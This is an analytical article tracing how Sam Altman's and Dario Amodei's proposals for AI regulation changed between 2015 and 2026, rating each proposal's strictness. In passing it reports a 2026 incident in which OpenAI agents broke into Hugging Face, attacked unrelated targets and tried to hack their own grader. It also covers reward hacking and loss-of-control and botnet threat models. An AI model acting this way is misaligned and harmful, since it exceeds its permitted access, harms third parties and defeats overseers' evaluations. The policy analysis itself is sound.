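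| A threshold that never moved | The limit appears in the original statement, and the executive accepts rules once models cross it | He opposes a bill that covers only the models he had said he was worried about |

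## Sam Altman's public statements, 2015 to 2026

Altman began writing about how to regulate AI before OpenAI existed, and he has returned to the subject at every stage of the company's growth. His proposals covered different models and gave the final decision to different people, so the change in his position looks more complicated when they are read in full. Critics who say he reversed himself usually compare his 2023 testimony with one answer from 2025.

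### 2015: rules for a machine that nobody had built

In early 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups, and published two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he described it as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought the machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them, and to wipe them out while pursuing some other goal with resources they needed. He would not say whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years away.

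In the second post, Altman proposed a new regulatory agency, because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. Regulators would look for groups that were training a superhuman machine or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how. Beyond some checkpoint, the law could make developers work only on computers with no network connection, have a person intervene before each new round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. The first superhuman machine would be required not to harm humanity and, apart from detecting other such machines, to have no effect on the world. Governments would fund research by groups that complied and make long-term plans for how people and machines could live together.

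These rules are a 5 on the strictness scale because they limit how a company may train a model, and they may be the strictest Altman has ever proposed. Taken literally, the rule for the first superhuman machine would have stopped its makers from using it for anything except finding others. Altman wrote that nobody yet knew how to build such a rule into a machine, and that the development safeguards would probably catch only accidental errors. He also wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible, in keeping with his view that governments often regulate technology too much.

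Altman gave up nothing by making the proposal, because it applied only to a machine that he thought was probably decades away and he had no AI company for it to restrict. Without an AI company, he also had no obvious rivals to burden or product to advertise, so it is hard to explain the warning in those terms. He proposed an AI laboratory to Musk a few months later, so he may already have been thinking about one. But the posts are still the best evidence that he took the danger seriously before he could profit from saying so.

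### 2023: a licence above a threshold

By May 2023, Altman had products that regulation could hurt. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4, its most advanced model, in March. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told the judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a crucial threshold of capability. He also suggested incentives for companies that complied fully, safety standards that a broad range of experts would keep up to date, and possibly an intergovernmental body to oversee AI.

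The written proposal is milder than people remember because a law could satisfy it by requiring registration instead of licensing. Such a law would rate no higher than a 2 or a 3, since the government would learn only that a model exists. Altman's recommendations in person were firmer and rate a 4. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman first recommended a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He then asked for safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and for independent audits.

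His written testimony was also milder about the danger. In it he discussed disinformation, cyberattacks, harm to children, lost jobs and information about weapons, and said that OpenAI was developing tests for capabilities that could destabilise public safety and national security. He did not repeat his 2015 warning that AI could end humanity. He returned to that warning within two weeks, on 30 May, when he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

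Between the two, on 22 May, he published *Governance of superintelligence* with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would audit and inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how the developer deployed its models. They also suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how fast capability grew each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. This was pacing, which Altman and Amodei argued for in public three years later. It would be a 5 if governments made it law.

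The same post contains his clearest statement of the threshold exemption. The three wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant level of capability without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought existing systems were about as risky as other internet technologies. So under Altman's plan, OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4 without a licence. We therefore can't tell from the 2023 statements alone whether he would accept a licence requirement for a model that OpenAI wanted to release. The exemption doesn't make the plan insincere, since he may have been right about GPT-4.

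### 2025: the "disastrous" answer

On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He acknowledged that the technology would "create new risk areas" and said that this was why OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. He proposed no regulation, and most of the statement was about benefits, data centres and the need for American AI to prevail over an authoritarian version.

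He had also become much more optimistic. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI might solve many of humanity's problems, but that this was "not the default case". In 2025 he expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". His requests appeared to follow his stated beliefs about risk, because he described a smaller danger and asked for weaker rules. But he gave no evidence that the danger had shrunk, and he now thought AGI was less than four years away.

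Altman had proposed no rules himself, so everything he said about regulation that day was in answer to a senator's question, in the senator's terms. When asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, he said "disastrous". Hardly any witness would have defended a process described that way, and the European law does not in fact make developers of general-purpose models wait for a regulator's approval. His answer shows that he opposed broad, burdensome approval, but he could still have wanted licences for a few very powerful models.

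Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses a more neutral question, whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, needed to set standards for AI. Altman replied that he didn't think it was needed, though it could be helpful. NIST's standards are usually voluntary, so he was lukewarm about a measure that rates only 1 on the scale. Two years earlier he had praised NIST's framework for managing AI risk and said that OpenAI was working out how to apply it to its own models.

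Altman wanted a single federal approach with a light touch instead of separate state laws, and said he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. This and his support for "sensible regulation" put him somewhere between 1 and 3.

Altman's written statement is better evidence of a change than the word "disastrous", because he did not write it in answer to a senator's question. The subjects of the hearings explain part of the difference, since the 2023 subcommittee asked him about rules for AI and the 2025 committee asked him about computing and innovation. But he had wanted a licensing agency for the approach to AGI, and he now expected AGI within four years. Because a new agency would take years to set up, he had good reason to raise the proposal again.

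### Early 2026: testing without a veto

By February 2026, Altman was again asking for stronger oversight. At a summit in New Delhi, he said AI needed immediate safeguards and proposed an international body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day after an executive order set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. In it, the company asked Congress to make testing compulsory for the most capable models, which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would evaluate before public release. Large developers would also publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and pay for a yearly independent audit. OpenAI named far more serious dangers than Altman had in his 2025 testimony: cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, recursive self-improvement,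 and a loss of human control that could end in catastrophe.

But CAISI would have no power to "approve or block deployments". It would test the model and recommend changes. The company would publish the findings, explain its response, and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. The plan is therefore a 3. Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would also preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, but states could still regulate matters such as child protection and electricity.

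Sixteen days later the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision critique with the same title. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that without a power to withhold permission, the "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory. Publishing bad results would embarrass a company, and it could still be sued if its model did severe harm. She thinks this may be enough for most of the framework but not for the worst dangers, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

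She also objects to the deadline. If CAISI can evaluate four models in the time the law allows and companies submit six, two could go on sale before their evaluations are finished. The law would therefore be least effective when the agency was busiest, and a company could time its submission for a busy period. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of allowing the model to be sold without a finished evaluation.

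Her third worry is that Congress might override state laws before the federal system could work. California's SB 53 is already in force, but there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI never defined the "severe risk" on which several provisions of its plan depend. The plan partly answers this objection because it calls for the federal framework to be in place before state laws are preempted. But Congress could decide that the framework was in place on the day it passed a law, while compulsory testing would start only once CAISI had enough expertise, so state rules could disappear years before federal testing began.

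OpenAI said it withheld the veto because it wanted several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that preventing one government office from deciding what a company may publish has legitimate liberal value, but she adds that OpenAI has removed the only hard stop in the system. In August, Altman expressed a related fear that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reported. That fear supports having several evaluators, but not letting the companies make the final decision, since they are among the few he is worried about.

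Altman's international proposals that summer were potentially stricter. In a June post by Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI supported an international body that could slow AI development (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). At that month's summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, Altman urged governments to set global standards instead of relying on AI companies to do it (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*, 2026). Shared standards also fit OpenAI's commercial interests. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said he hoped they would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", which OpenAI sells (Semafor, *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*).

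In early July, Altman argued that rival powers had managed to govern dangerous technologies together before. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that inspectors can physically examine a nuclear plant but have little way of seeing what a company is training inside a data centre.

### The incident of July 2026 and the months after it

On 29 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman told people on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked this change of position to the break-in. The article named no bill and described no mechanism, but a law that slows development rates a 5. OpenAI's request to Congress eight weeks earlier rated a 3.

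OpenAI set out its new position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane called for mandatory national rules covering only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and for governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. But his list of what Congress should do was closer to the June blueprint, with testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity, incident reports and measures of self-improvement. The company's plan for a federal law was therefore less strict than what Altman, six weeks earlier, had told Congress he supported.

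On 12 September Altman agreed with Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, Constantin reports. By October he was explaining to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information. Its article *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

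There is good evidence that the July incident mattered. One of the rules Lehane proposed addresses that kind of incident, requiring a company to promptly notify any organisation whose security its models had breached during development or testing. Lehane also announced support for four California bills and said that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in the models' capabilities. That is a different reason from the security breach, which Altman said he had felt "viscerally", but both are new evidence about risk.

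But Altman had other reasons to speak up that week. The day before his visit to Congress, employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had published their appeal for tools to slow AI development. The White House was also due to finish a framework for AI safety by 1 August. The incident can't explain the earlier calls for regulation either, since Altman had called for an international regulator in February and OpenAI had asked for mandatory testing in June. At most, it can explain why he went from wanting tests to wanting a slowdown.

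### The November limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They feared that competition between companies and between countries would leave ordinary people with less and less control over the future, but they still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The same day, Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

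Landymore mocks Altman, the head of one of the biggest AI companies, for worrying about the speed of AI as though someone else were responsible for it. Altman would answer by pointing to the race between companies. OpenAI argued that without shared rules a cautious laboratory falls behind, and said that its own pause in training that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is a reasonable argument for a shared limit, but it would be more convincing if the proposal had included a specific limit and an enforcer.

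He and Brockman did suggest a way to measure progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued a week earlier that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads three words, and just before each one it had given the correct word a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64:

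(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, which is a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, here about 1.39, and call it the loss. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. For example, companies might agree not to train a model with a perplexity below 4 on some standard text until they could reliably monitor their existing models.

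Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit. First, loss is measured after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. It therefore misses much of what makes models capable. Second, companies could game it. Third, a limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

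An outside test gives some idea of how much the first problem matters. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared downloadable models with the same perplexity over time. Their scores on a general capability index still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but doubts whether the result would apply to closed models once companies could improve them only in other ways. Companies would presumably put more effort into those other ways, so the cap might slow progress by less.

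Even so, halving the speed of AI progress would be an enormous change, far larger than anything in the June blueprint. But Altman has not named a number, so he could instead be proposing a floor well below the perplexity of any model that OpenAI planned to train, which would change nothing. Pachocki accepted a small disadvantage by publishing OpenAI's figures, which he acknowledged would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

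### Did he reverse himself?

The table compares what Altman or OpenAI asked for at each point.

| Date | Main request | Models covered | Who decides on a release | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Inspections, limits on development and strict rules for the first superhuman machine | Superhuman machines | Government sets the limits | 5 |
| May 2023 | A licensing agency and an international authority | Those above a capability threshold | Government | 4 |
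| May 2025 | One federal approach with a light touch | Not stated | Company | 1 to 3 |
| 2 June 2026 | Mandatory CAISI testing and preemption of state frontier-safety laws | The most capable | Company | 3 |
| 29 July 2026 | Legislation to slow development | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| 9 September 2026 | Mandatory national rules, with shared standards for slowing or stopping | Those of a handful of laboratories | Company, unless the shared standards become law | 3, or 5 if they do |
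| 30 November 2026 | Agreed limits on superintelligence | Those that would pass a limit | Not stated | 1, or 5 if made law |

Altman reversed his position on government approval of AI models. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could refuse a company permission to release a model, but in June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress not to create one. He did not clearly revive the idea in the following months. His tougher proposals of late 2026 are about how fast AI should advance, so they do not simply restore his 2023 position. In its June plan, OpenAI says that no single company should decide the pace of AI, yet it leaves every release decision to the company that built the model.

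One fair defence of Altman's 2025 answer is that he only ever wanted licences for models above a threshold, and the "disastrous" question did not mention one. That defence doesn't cover the June 2026 blueprint, which applied only to the most capable models and still ruled out a veto. By then OpenAI was warning of early signs of recursive self-improvement and of a catastrophic loss of control, so it is hard to argue that the technology was still too weak for the rules he had proposed in 2023. If he had come to oppose licences for such models, his view of licensing had changed.

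Altman's proposals for regulation have covered a similarly limited set of models throughout: superhuman machines in 2015, models above a capability threshold in 2023, and the models of a handful of laboratories in 2026. He has also consistently preferred national or international rules to state ones. In 2026, however, OpenAI began to support state bills as a stopgap until Congress acted, though it had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier.

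Altman has also consistently called for international oversight, with one exception. He asked all governments to regulate AI in 2015, proposed a body like the IAEA in 2023 and again in February 2026, and then took the idea to the G7 and the United Nations. But the only international goal in his written testimony of May 2025 was for American AI to win. The 2025 hearing therefore looks more like an exception than a step in a steady change of view. This fits with him adapting to his audience, but it fits equally well with a sincere worry about China that faded as the models became more alarming.

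His speeches alone can't settle which of these is true, because he risked little by giving them, whatever he believed. They do rule out the claims that he discovered the danger of AI when he had a product to sell, since he had described it in 2015, and that his view of licensing never changed. But neither his written testimony nor the superintelligence post of 2023 specified the threshold, so he could still set it just above whatever OpenAI is about to release. The natural next test of his support for legislation to slow AI is whether he backs a particular bill with a specific limit that would bind OpenAI.

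## Dario Amodei's public statements, 2016 to 2026

Amodei's requests for regulation, like Altman's, went from strict to mild and back to strict, but Amodei has published an explanation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that he asked for mild rules while the dangers of AI were too vague to legislate about, and for stronger ones once the dangers had become concrete. This explanation fits his 2026 statements fairly well, but it leaves out his first request to Congress.

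### A paper on accidents and a Senate hearing

Amodei moved from biology into AI in 2014. In 2016, while he was at Google, he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid breaking things, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because it was rewarded when its sensors detected no mess.

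The paper called for research and not for government action, so it has no rating on the strictness scale. It does show that Amodei was working on the dangers of AI five years before Anthropic existed. The problem it illustrated with a covered-up mess has since occurred. In the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

In July 2023, two months after Altman's first hearing, Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He compared near-future models to cars and aeroplanes, and said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government security experts. Under this proposal, a company could not have released a model that failed, so his position rates a 4. He also wanted more money for NIST,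 because the science of testing AI was still immature.

### Asking for transparency

By October 2024 Anthropic was asking for less regulation than it had before. That month it published a case for "targeted regulation," under which companies would have to publish their safety policies and governments would find ways to check and encourage compliance. It also warned that governments should act within eighteen months because time to prevent harm was running out.

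Amodei took the same position in a June 2025 New York Times article, where he opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and proposed a national transparency standard instead. Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei thought that talk of doom had become exaggerated in 2023 and 2024, but that the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities ignored many of the threats. He warned that real danger was much nearer in 2026 than in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He still favoured limited rules, beginning with transparency, and said that much stronger ones would need clearer evidence of a specific danger.

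In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had ruled out doing very much on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. According to The Decoder, other critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since the rules Amodei was asking for at the time were among the weakest he has ever proposed.

### The June 2026 essay

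In his June essay, Amodei argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. In 2023, people who expected such rapid progress had trouble persuading anyone who looked only at what the models could do then.

Anthropic also didn't know what regulation to ask for. It thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity, but it could not tell what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written in advance might have missed the worst of them while creating pointless paperwork. Amodei says Anthropic had seen this happen with its responsible scaling policy, its own safety rules that tighten as models become more capable. If a company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of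 the work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy. He gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California safety bill of 2024.

Amodei supported transparency laws that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that legislators could later use that evidence to write precise rules.

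What changed his mind, he writes, was the evidence of the previous few months, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might not be far behind. It was therefore time for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. His proposal has five elements:

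- A qualified third party tests every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government can block or deter the use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. It can do so only for those four dangers, and the law protects companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
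- The testers can be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers secure their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), test their own defences, and work with the government against major attackers.
- Developers promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The proposal is a 4. Only days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory tests without a power to block releases, so the two companies now disagreed about who should make the final decision on a release. Amodei also said that governments might need harsher measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

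By his own account, Amodei asked for milder policies partly because he didn't expect to get stronger ones, a reason unrelated to evidence. He writes that the milder policies were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". He welcomes the public backlash against unregulated AI because it has made politicians unusually open to action.

The evidence that persuaded him also didn't come from transparency laws, though his theory suggests it would have. California's had been in force for only a few months, and Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do by building and testing it. This can still fit his theory, because Anthropic published what it found, but the company might have made the same discovery without any state transparency law.

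### 12 September 2026

Three months later Amodei decided that testing was no longer enough. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

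His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies host embedded evaluators who can check whether the companies keep their promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The second step rates a 1 as an agreement among companies, but would rate a 5 if governments made the limits law.

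Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. In his view, that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control later ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can now see what can go wrong by studying current models. He thinks a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability.

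The essay came at the end of a week in which an Anthropic employee had publicly resigned, warning of possible doom. Members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep them in session to act on AI, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the events that followed, all in US Eastern time.

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m., and about an hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". This surprised people because Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's data centres.

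Altman replied at 12.30 p.m. that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In a Fortune interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though "the details need working through". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, while Huang disagreed, according to Parekh. Late that night Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

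Musk and Hassabis had made no commitments by the end of the day. Altman had accepted the first of Amodei's steps and agreed with the aim of the second. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

Anthropic's executives were more specific after the essay. Berkowitz reported that Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe. This repeated the June proposal and still rates a 4.

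### The draft bill of October

While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill that did not mention one. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

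The draft still rates a 4, like the June proposal, but it is much weaker. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model for an "unacceptable" risk, even if the risk wasn't imminent, and he counted automated research as one of the four dangers. Suppose a company trains a model that can't hack a bank or design a virus but can do most of the work of building a successor that could. A regulator would have grounds to stop it under the June proposal, but under the draft the company could answer that the harm was neither imminent nor caused by this model.

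In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release, and that it read like a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft merely translated the June framework into legal language for offices that had asked to see it. He said it didn't contain everything the company wanted, partly because the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply and finds it inadequate, because people understand a bill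 that a company circulates to be what the company is asking for. Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing speed limits but not for the narrow conditions for blocking a model, since Amodei had proposed broader ones in June. Within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### The five principles of November

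Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his pacing essay, with an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or licensed third parties test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
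3. Outside evaluators work inside each company.
4. A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

This is a 5, and the strictest proposal Amodei has made. He also changed his position on state laws. In June Anthropic had asked Congress not to block them unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Now Amodei wanted states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

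The fourth and newest principle is a compulsory wait before a new model does research. If each model starts helping to build the next as soon as it is ready, progress can speed up with every generation. The wait interrupts this and gives people time to study the model. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to the need to balance safety against pressure from investors.

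Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540. Only the longer waits come close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Even these totals are upper limits on the delay, because the company can continue research with its older models during each wait.

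### Why he rejects a full stop

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. A halt would give up AI's benefits to avoid a danger that he thinks careful work can mostly remove. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

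Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that good practice solves most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. This disagreement matters more than any detail of the five principles because, if Mowshowitz is right, a well-run company that goes a little slower still leads to disaster, and Häggström's advice to stop is better.

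Amodei's other main reason is China. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. According to Parekh, he puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. But he wants to gain a year or two, so by his figures the democracies probably can't slow down enough alone. China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it can't get enough chips. This helps explain why he has asked for export controls on advanced chips alongside almost every other proposal.

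### Does evidence explain the changes?

| Date | Main request | Who decides on a release | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Tests that a model must pass | Government | 4 |
| October 2024 to January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Company | 2 |
| June 2026 | A regulator like the one for aviation | Government | 4 |
| 12 September 2026 | Embedded evaluators and agreed limits on pace; from Anthropic, a testing law | Government, under the testing law | 4, or 5 if the limits became law |
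| October 2026 | A draft bill with narrow grounds for blocking | Government, in extreme cases | 4 |
| 30 November 2026 | The five principles | Government, including for internal training | 5 |

Amodei took the two tougher positions of June and September 2026 after the evidence he cites for them appeared. Mythos Preview preceded the June essay. The Hugging Face incident happened in July, and the evaluator METR published its investigation about two weeks before the September essay. He had also said in advance that clearer evidence would justify stronger rules.

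The earlier change, from a 4 in 2023 to a 2 in 2024, is harder to explain with his theory. In the June essay he writes as though Anthropic considered the uncertainties of 2023 and 2024 and settled on transparency. He doesn't mention that he asked for compulsory tests in 2023, making the same comparison to aeroplanes that he made three years later. No reassuring evidence about AI appeared between the 2023 and 2024 positions. By January 2026 he was describing the danger as considerably closer than in 2023 while asking for weaker rules, so for more than a year his requests did not follow his stated beliefs about risk.

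Amodei has a reasonable defence. Anthropic adopted its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, after his testimony, so what he learned from it about rigid lists was new. But that experience is evidence about how to regulate AI, not about how dangerous it is. The law he wanted in 2023 also need not have contained a rigid list, since Congress could have let an agency set and revise the tests.

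Political pressure doesn't explain that change well either, because Anthropic published its case for targeted regulation before the November 2024 election. But politics may explain why Amodei stayed at a 2 for so long. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Amodei had warned the Senate of this danger and predicted roughly when it would arise. Two weeks later, in the New York Times, he was still asking only for transparency. That fits his admission that nothing stronger felt possible better than it fits a lack of evidence.

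Amodei asked for less regulation when asking was politically difficult, but still for more than the government would have liked. In the same article, he opposed a moratorium that many Republicans wanted, and he was still asking for a binding law while Altman was telling the Senate that NIST standards weren't needed.

The draft bill is clearer evidence against him. If his requests followed the evidence, they should have become stricter after July 2026, but in the autumn Anthropic was offering Congress something weaker than it had proposed in June. The stricter outline appeared only after safety advocates had attacked the draft. There was also new evidence in those weeks, as METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But the Democrats had also just won Congress, and Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI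 rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they were expected to be more willing to regulate. These possible causes all fell within six weeks, so the timing can't show which one changed his position.

Waiting for evidence of a danger also risks acting too late. If Congress needs two years to pass a law and the next danger appears one year after the first clear sign of it, anyone who waits for that sign before asking for a law will get it a year late. Amodei himself argues that legislatures are slow, and says that the policies of mid-2026 were already at least a year behind the technology. He proposes laying the foundations for a faster response, but he has not said what test result would show that AI had become more like nuclear material than like an aeroplane, or what would persuade Anthropic to stop. If he named such results in advance, outsiders could check whether he acted on them.

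### Who would benefit from his proposals

On the day the September essay came out, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Critics had said similar things about his earlier proposals. Anthropic was indeed usually already doing much of what it wanted the law to require, so such rules placed little extra burden on it. It had published a responsible scaling policy before it asked for transparency laws, and it accepted embedded evaluators on the day it asked governments to impose them on others.

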